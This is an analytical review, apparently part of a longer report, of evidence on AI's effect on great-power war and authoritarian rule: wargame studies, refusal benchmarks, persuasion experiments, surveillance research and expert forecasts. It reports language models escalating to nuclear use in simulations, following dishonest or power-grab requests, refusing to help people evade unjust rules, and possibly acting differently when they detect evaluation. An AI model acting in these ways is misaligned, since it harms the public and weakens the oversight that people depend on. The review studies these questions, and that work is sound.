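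Public support raised every model's score, but the effect of the motive behind preventive war varied between models, so Chupilkin's description of the results as "remarkably consistent" across models is only partly fair. Governments that relied on different models could get very different advice.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Newer models have played much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose their actual move. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, which the opponent couldn't tell from a deliberate move.

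In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it deliberately.

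Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every contest with another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Escalating under a deadline resembles the reasoning behind preventive war. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario. One scenario also included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again, so models' arguments that they had to act before it was too late partly repeated their instructions.

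Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. They used real countries as the state making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

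The two studies' results differ less than these figures suggest, because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it. Reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% per decision. The rest of the gap probably comes from the format. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and either won or lost, while Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions had no opponent and no later consequences.

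The models' answers in the larger study also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies. They had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether the models were more or less cautious than officials would be.

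### Dishonest instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines refuse improper orders less often than people do, with small sums of money at stake. Some participants instructed a person, and others a machine, to do a task for them, such as reporting the result of a die roll that paid more for higher numbers.

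People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do, for example when they could set it a goal such as earning more. Machines were much more likely than human agents to follow openly dishonest instructions. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

The experiment supports the claim that AI could remove a check on people in power. Giving orders to a machine may also make the person in charge more willing to ask for something wrong, a reason that the argument about obedient soldiers leaves out. For example, a president could tell an AI system to make sure he wins an election, and never have to order fraud himself.

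But the gap between machines and people may be a different size in an army. A paid participant who refuses to lie about a die roll loses very little, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, which makes soldiers more obedient than the participants were. On the other hand, a soldier ordered to shoot protesters has a much stronger reason to refuse than a participant asked to cheat.

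### Requests for help with a power grab

Some 2026 studies test directly whether commercial models will help someone take power illegitimately. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models, which on average refused 23.6% of requests for help with a power grab. This is six percentage points more than the sum of the refusal rates for a power grab's two components, so the models seem to respond to something specific to power grabs. They were also less likely to help someone take power from a whole society. But they refused power-grab requests only slightly more often than control requests, 20.3% of which they refused.

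Models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. A plotter could choose the most compliant model, so a few strict ones provide little protection if others are equally capable. Even the strictest model refused far less often than the automated military units in the earlier example, which refused 95% of the time. But a chatbot's answer to a written request is only indirect evidence of how a weapon would respond to an order, and developers could train military systems to refuse more often.

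Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, with requests at six levels of difficulty. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the direct requests, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused fewer. At the hardest level, where the request looked like ordinary programming work but was part of a plainly authoritarian project, all five models mostly complied. Other language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgement.

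The result from the hardest level is more worrying, because modern governments divide large projects into many routine tasks. Human programmers may not object to a small task either, but some would eventually notice the purpose of the whole project. A model given each task separately may never have enough information to recognize it.

More refusals would not always protect freedom. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Such a model could deny help to a dissident trying to avoid censorship. The important ability is telling a legitimate government from an illegitimate one, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

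### AI against expert persuaders

Elected leaders who dismantle democracy usually need to win votes first. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations, on whether AI is better than skilled humans at changing people's minds. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

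The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap was 5.9 points for professional canvassers and 8.2 for ordinary participants.

AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

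In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A generous assumption is that each point of opinion is worth a percentage point of the vote. A campaign that held such conversations with a tenth of the electorate would then gain about 1.3 percentage points if people voted immediately, but only 0.2 if they voted months later. Either gain could decide a close election, though both are smaller than the 2.9 points that radio is estimated to have added to the Nazi vote in March 1933. Few voters would agree to a 14-minute political conversation without payment. A campaign could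 repeat its conversations, but the experiments didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last.

Rival parties could use the same technology, which would cancel much of any one party's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the models would still have influence, because they can decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. A government that controlled those companies could stop its opponents from using the models to make their case. This seems a more plausible route to authoritarian consolidation than one unusually persuasive campaign.

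### From the laboratory to a government

Results about particular models go out of date quickly. Payne published his results for GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and Hall was testing GPT-5.4 the next month. Newer models aren't always safer. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never try to persuade people of extreme views, such as support for terrorism, but that Gemini 3 Pro nearly always does when asked. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, since Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that someone is evaluating it.

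No experiment reproduces what a leader has to lose. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that a mistake could kill their own families. Neither a language model nor an expert in a wargame faces that risk. Fear can make leaders more careful, but it can also make them strike first, so experiments without it could overstate or understate the risk of escalation.

A more basic problem with the wargames is that they test what a model does in place of a leader or a team of advisers, while governments are more likely to use models to help the people who make the final decision. A better test would compare the choices of officials who get advice from a model with those of officials who don't, but none of the five war studies did this. The tests of refusal are closer to real use, because a plotter could make the same kinds of request to the same commercial models.

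These experiments measure tendencies, not the probability of war or dictatorship. Suppose that a dangerous crisis between great powers occurs in 5% of years, that leaders consult a model in half of these crises, and that it recommends escalation 20% of the time. Suppose also that one in ten leaders who would otherwise have held back follows the advice. The model would then cause an escalation in 0.05% of years, or about once in 2,000 years. If half of those leaders followed the advice, the figure would be once in 400 years. The experiments provide evidence only about how often the model recommends escalation. An estimate for coups would have the same problem, because a model's refusal rate doesn't measure how many people would attempt one or how much they would need the model's help.

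## How states already use AI for repression and war

Governments already use AI to watch their citizens and fight wars, so some evidence comes from practice as well as from theory and experiments. Most of these systems are much simpler than those that might replace an army or a ministry. The best-measured case is facial recognition in China, where the finance ministry keeps a database of what local police forces buy.

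### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. They also collected 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, then matched these events to the contracts by quarter and prefecture, the level of government below a province.

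More unrest in one quarter led to more police purchases in the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, a prefecture signed roughly 0.7 more police contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as an economic slump, might still have caused both the unrest and the police's software purchases. The researchers therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can determine whether a local protest happens, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. This method produces an estimate almost twice as large as the simple comparison does. However, the estimate depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 divisions is only about a fifth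 larger.

The researchers tested whether the technology worked by comparing how the weather affected unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. Weather that favoured unrest produced about a quarter less unrest where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average. The reduction was more than half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, which suggests that better-run local government doesn't explain the result. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level in the simplest version of the analysis.

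Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and more of their recruits worked at desks. The forces therefore needed fewer people on the streets but still needed people to use the software.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and a rough calculation suggests its effect may be small. Suppose a regime has a 4% annual risk of ending, which is typical of single-party rule. Removals by uprisings and public pressure make up about a fifth of the exits in Svolik's data. If AI prevented a quarter of those removals, the annual risk would fall to 3.8%, and the chance of lasting 25 years would rise from 36% to 38%. This assumes that AI prevents revolutions at the same rate as local protests, which nobody has tested.

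The technology has not stopped large protests. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how opposition to China's Covid lockdowns grew for months in 2022 despite heavy surveillance and censorship, until protesters openly criticised the national leadership. The government abandoned most of its restrictions that December, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

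### Selling surveillance abroad

Repression also helped Chinese AI companies grow. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected (49% more), many of them for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technologies. American sales had no such bias. However, the researchers relied mainly on public announcements, and American companies may not have announced sales to autocracies.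 China still differed from other exporters when the researchers excluded the United States.

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to fall at the same time. The technology may have contributed to that decline, but a government facing unrest could also have bought cameras and restricted the opposition as parts of the same crackdown. Mature democracies that imported the same technology showed no such decline. They also bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5 for the other countries, probably because they are richer. Owning the technology is therefore a poor measure of authoritarian consolidation.

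### What frightened people don't write

Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo once relied mainly on people to find and delete forbidden posts. As the number of internet users passed a billion, the platforms turned to AI that scans text, pictures and video and can block material immediately, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression makes the AI systems used for control worse, because people censor themselves and leave the systems less to learn from. Yang tested this with about ten million Weibo posts and a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). In a summary that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he says that AI censors less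 accurately where there has been more repression. The problem gets worse in a crisis, when people begin to say what they think, and collecting more data doesn't easily solve it.

Censors can, however, learn from people who speak freely in other countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, an article by Yang and a colleague, points out that data from democracies can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. Modern language models may make this easier because developers train them on text from much of the world.

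Yang's finding is consistent with the research on facial recognition. Frightened people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces, so the police can identify people at a protest even if they could not have predicted who would come. AI is therefore more useful for punishing known opponents than for measuring hidden discontent.

A government also has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any threshold is dangerous, because the police will punish loyal citizens if it is low and miss real threats if it is high. The paper describes China as repeatedly tightening control and then abruptly loosening it.

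In the earlier example, a country of ten million people has 10,000 plotters, and a system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. A stricter threshold might flag 60% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. The police would then wrongly suspect about 10,000 people instead of 99,900, but they would miss 4,000 plotters instead of 100.

### New uses in autocracies and democracies

Some officials now want language models to help with surveillance as well as censorship. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to flag members of the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority whom the police considered high-risk. The request is weak evidence that anyone built the system.

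A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran's government was using drones, facial recognition and a phone app to enforce its headscarf laws. Less than a year later, protests spread across the country. The authorities cut off the internet, and the crackdown killed more than 3,000 people by the government's own count. Surveillance had not stopped people from protesting, and the government still depended on men who were willing to shoot them.

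Hungary, which V-Dem classed as an electoral autocracy, passed a law in 2025 that let the government ban Budapest's Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The march still drew one of its largest crowds ever, and the legal power to use facial recognition did not keep Viktor Orbán's party from losing the April 2026 election.

Democracies use similar systems under stronger legal limits. London's police used live facial recognition to scan more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, which helped them make 962 arrests. In the United States, immigration agents have identified people on the street with a face-scanning phone app. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. This plan is the most worrying of these examples for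 democracy because it connects automated surveillance with punishment for political speech.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The sharpest dispute over these limits concerned Anthropic, which had an American defence contract worth up to $200 million. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wanted permission for every lawful use. It said it didn't plan to do either, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product.

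Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the department's terms in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that might not hold if models improve.

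The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate risk designation.

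The dispute suggests that one developer's refusal is a weak safeguard when the government can punish the company and turn to a competitor, though it is not evidence that the government planned mass surveillance. The courts and publicity gave Anthropic some protection, which a company in an autocracy probably would not have had.

### Targets and drones in current wars

AI can help armies find targets faster than people can check them. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, human approval provided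 little control.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones on an enormous scale. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch after a person has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

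The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American forces were using Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, within a targeting system called Maven to help identify and rank targets in Iran, even though the government had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

AI was used in all three wars but did not cause them, since the disputes behind them were much older. Its use may still affect a future war between great powers, because armies learn from other countries' wars. Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that systems tested in battle are spreading. They are less sure whether this makes great-power war more likely, because that depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

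### The struggle over chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, partly to slow Chinese military AI, and has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a fairly advanced chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China has answered American trade measures with its own controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products and weapons.

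The most worrying precedent is the American decision to cut off oil to Japan in 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later. Its navy was using up oil reserves it could not easily replace, so its leaders believed they had to act soon. A chip ban puts less pressure on a government to attack, because the chips it already has keep working, and China can make some of its own. The controls could still become more dangerous if Chinese leaders came to believe that a chip shortage would leave China permanently weaker.

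So far the US and Chinese governments have kept their dispute within trade policy. They have extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Nuclear promises and the US–China dialogue

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and China and the United States jointly made a similar commitment in 2024. Rendall and colleagues warn that an enemy could still deliberately mislead the AI systems these people rely on.

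In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The American and Chinese texts are almost identical on the main commitments, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the Chinese text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

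Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two countries should use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and opposed autonomous AI for major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account, quoted by Rediff, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

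If Bessent's version is accurate, the promise now covers much more than nuclear weapons. But neither side has published a definition of a "major" action or of human involvement, so twenty seconds spent approving a target might count as involvement. Neither side has explained how the other could check that it is keeping the promise.

The governments also disagree about wider rules for AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi has called for more international cooperation and open-source development, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). They could still warn each other about accidents, but the greater difficulty is getting both sides to use a channel. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down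 a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### Are the great powers closer to war?

AI has probably not brought the great powers much closer to fighting so far. It has intensified the rivalry between the United States and China and given them more to argue about, but their leaders met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. Some of this calm depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

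Recent clashes involving drones have also stayed limited. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland consulted its allies, and the incident did not escalate. India and Pakistan used large numbers of drones in four days of fighting in May 2025. Kempkey and colleagues count theirs among the most dangerous current rivalries because the two countries now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. But the patrons stayed out of the fighting, even though Pakistan was flying Chinese-made fighters.

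These cases suggest that not every exchange of fire involving drones will escalate quickly. They provide little evidence about a clash near Taiwan, where US and Chinese forces might both be in danger from the start.

### Why there is more evidence about repression

Repression happens every day, and governments leave records of it in contracts, arrests and deleted posts. Beraja and colleagues studied more than 8,000 combinations of place and quarter in China alone. Researchers who study great-power war must rely mostly on crises that ended peacefully. If historians found ten comparable, independent crises and none led to war, they could be 95% confident only that the chance of war in each was below about 26%.

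Near misses are also hard to interpret. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Historians could take this as evidence either that nuclear war almost happened or that human checks work.

There is more evidence about AI's effects on repression than on war, which makes those effects easier to estimate but doesn't mean that authoritarian consolidation is more likely than war. Most of this evidence concerns steps well short of consolidation, such as fewer protests or more cameras, often in countries that were already autocracies. Suppose careful study found that AI raises the chance of consolidation in some country by 1 to 5 percentage points, while its effect on the chance of great-power war could be anywhere from −5 to 20 points. The effect on war would be much less certain, but the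 middle of its range would be 7.5 points, compared with 3 for consolidation.

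## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers can measure little of AI's effect on great-power war, so they often ask experts to judge it. But few experts have estimated the probability of great-power war or authoritarian consolidation both with and without advanced AI. Most surveys ask how worried people are or which dangers they rank first.

### Dividing up an imagined catastrophe

In August 2020 an online survey went to 135 researchers at the main organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. Respondents supposed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred. In three of these, AI systems pursued the wrong goals and humans lost control. The other two were war and misuse.

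The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so the group as a whole didn't rate either war or misuse as clearly more likely. Individual researchers disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

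The survey's misuse scenario covered any deliberate misuse of AI, outside a war, that ended in existential catastrophe. This is different from authoritarian consolidation. The scenario would include a terrorist who released an engineered virus, but not a dictator who used AI to rule for 40 years and then lost power, because humanity could recover. The war scenario also required an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, so a war over Taiwan that killed 50,000 people would fall far short of it.

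The percentages also apply only if AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of that at 10%, and gave war a tenth of it, would put the chance of such a war at only 1%. Even as shares of that risk, the percentages may mean little, because the average answers for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%. A person with no opinion who split the total evenly among the six options, which included "other scenarios", would give each about 17%.

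### What AI researchers worry about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73%, as did dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. More respondents chose those levels for the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). War between states was not among the five scenarios that caused most concern, so these figures don't show how the researchers would rank it against authoritarian control.

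How concerned people are about a scenario is a poor measure of how likely they think it is. Grace and colleagues point out that people may call a scenario concerning because they think it is likely, because they think it would be disastrous, or both. The scenario of rulers using AI to control their populations also requires no change of regime. Rulers already do this, so a respondent could be certain it will happen and still expect no democracy to fall and no dictator to last longer.

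A later survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to answer in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 responses analysed, 3,718 included an answer to this question. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Concentration of power accounted for 3.9% of answers, and the paper's example of it concerns companies rather than governments. International competition or conflict accounted for 0.2%, or about seven people.

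These answers suggest that very few AI researchers had war in mind when they thought about AI, and a probability from someone who has hardly considered the question is weak evidence. The answers don't show that researchers consider great-power war unlikely. A researcher who saw a 10% chance of it might still write "jobs", because losing jobs seemed almost certain.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for asking for probabilities, which they think hid how varied and uncertain the researchers' opinions are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The first criticism is fair for war and dictatorship, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone predict how generals or presidents will behave. The point about hidden disagreement is weaker, because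 Grace and colleagues publish the whole spread of answers and say that readers shouldn't treat them as a reliable guide. Open-ended questions can show what people think about, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a war also needs some idea of how likely the war is.

### Foreign-policy and security experts

Experts in international politics are more worried about war. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses to a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran between April and June 2026. Respondents thought that military use of AI makes great-power conflict more likely, and mentioned loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and hasty mistakes. Their main domestic concerns included democratic backsliding, job losses and the power of AI companies over their own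 regulators. Only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

The answer about war shows whether experts think AI raises the risk, but not by how much. An expert would agree with the statement whether they thought AI raised the chance of war from 20% to 21% or doubled it.

Respondents disagreed about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only two or three and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. Very few chose the middle of the scale. The number matters for both outcomes, because the fear of a rival's decisive advantage and the danger of a small group having exclusive access both depend on few actors having advanced AI. About half of these experts therefore expect a world in which both dangers would be smaller.

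*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Just over half (54%) believed that AI will increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Respondents thought the greatest military danger was AI speeding up decisions beyond human command. With nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack, although history better supports Karl Mueller's view that wars rarely start by accident.

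The same people each chose the three greatest threats that AI poses to American national security. Misuse by adversaries was chosen by 72%, automated disinformation by 51%, and flaws in the security of AI systems and the gradual handing over of decisions to AI by 39% each. A seizure of power by American leaders was not among these four. That may reflect the question as much as their beliefs, since officials normally use "national security" to refer to threats from abroad.

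The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% of the geopolitical strategists the American think tank surveyed expect another world war within ten years, the same share as in its *Welcome to 2035* (2025). The survey, which was not about AI, ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025. Semafor reports that it had about 450 respondents from 72 countries, and that 70% of them predicted a conflict over Taiwan, up from 65% a year earlier.

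The share of respondents who predict a world war can differ widely from the average probability they assign to one. If 40% answer yes because they think a world war is more likely than not, their probabilities could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and everyone else's anywhere from 0% to 50%. The average across all respondents could then be as low as 20% or as high as 70%.

Even a 20% chance in ten years would be far above the historical rate. Past wars suggest a little over a 20% chance of a great-power war in 30 years, which is only about 8% per decade, and world wars are rarer than wars between two great powers. The strategists may know something about the present that historical averages miss, such as how badly relations over Taiwan have deteriorated. But some of them may have said yes to a war they considered only a serious possibility, in which case their average estimate could be below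 20%.

### The chance that large democracies become authoritarian

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the most useful probabilities for authoritarian consolidation. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and it collected these forecasts in May and June 2026.

Among the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research company, classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median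 expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

This forecast is very pessimistic, because a country would have to become much less democratic than Hungary was under Orbán to count as authoritarian. The British index still rated Hungary a flawed democracy in 2024, six years after V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy, and it has a "hybrid" category between its democracies and its authoritarian regimes.

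The historical record gives a far lower figure. If each of the eight countries had a 0.2% annual risk, which seems a reasonable starting point for a rich, old democracy, the chance of two or more failures in 14 years would be about 2%. The experts' estimates imply a risk of about 12% for each country over that period, or 0.9% a year, if the risks are independent. The implied risk for each country would be lower if the experts expected AI to weaken several democracies at once.

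Experts who gave high estimates argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and would widen the range of possible political outcomes. The second reason seems stronger, because researchers found no decline in the quality of elections in existing democracies that imported surveillance AI. But no democracy has yet had to cope with machines that can do almost every job, so past rates may be of little use if that happens by 2030.

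The 25% also assumes rapid progress, which may well not happen. If rapid progress has a 20% chance (an invented figure) and the risk is 2% without it, the overall chance that at least two of the eight become authoritarian by 2040 is about 7%. That is compatible with the panel's main forecast, in which the number hardly changes.

### Davidson's estimate for the United States

In 2025, Tom Davidson estimated that the chance of a coup in the United States over 30 years was about 10%, compared with about 2% without AI. This implies that AI adds about 8 percentage points to the risk.

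Davidson's figure without AI matches Daniel Treisman's statistical estimate, which also implies a 2% chance that American democracy breaks down within 30 years. But the recent fall in the country's democracy score suggests a risk closer to 7%. If 2% is too low, the estimate with AI may be too low as well, though how much depends on how AI affects the risk. Davidson's two figures imply that AI makes the annual risk about five times as high. Starting from a 6% risk over 30 years, a fivefold increase in the annual risk would bring the total to about 27%. If AI instead added 8 percentage points to whatever risk already existed, the total would be 14%.

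The estimate is the judgement of one researcher who specialises in this danger, so he has thought about it carefully but may also give it too much weight. No one can derive the 10% from data, because it depends on guesses about when AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials, whether the government will let it do so, and whether anyone in power will then try to take advantage. Small disagreements about each step produce very different totals. If each of the three steps had a probability of 46%, the result would be about 10%. At 60% each it would be about 22%, and at 30% each about 3%.

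### Catastrophes with many deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%.

Most great-power wars would not meet this threshold. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, over six years. A nuclear war could meet it, but it's uncertain which nuclear wars forecasters included. The institute describes the catastrophe in one place as "directly caused by AI" and in others as "AI-related". If an American president attacked China because he feared its progress in AI, the war would fit the second description better.

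Experts also attribute more of the total danger to AI if it progresses rapidly. In that case, the median expert expects a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and attributes about two-thirds of the danger to AI. If progress is slow, the share is about 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the older dangers were large enough on their own. The first group comes close to counting AI as a cause of any catastrophe in which it is present, and by that standard almost any war after 2030 would be attributed to AI.

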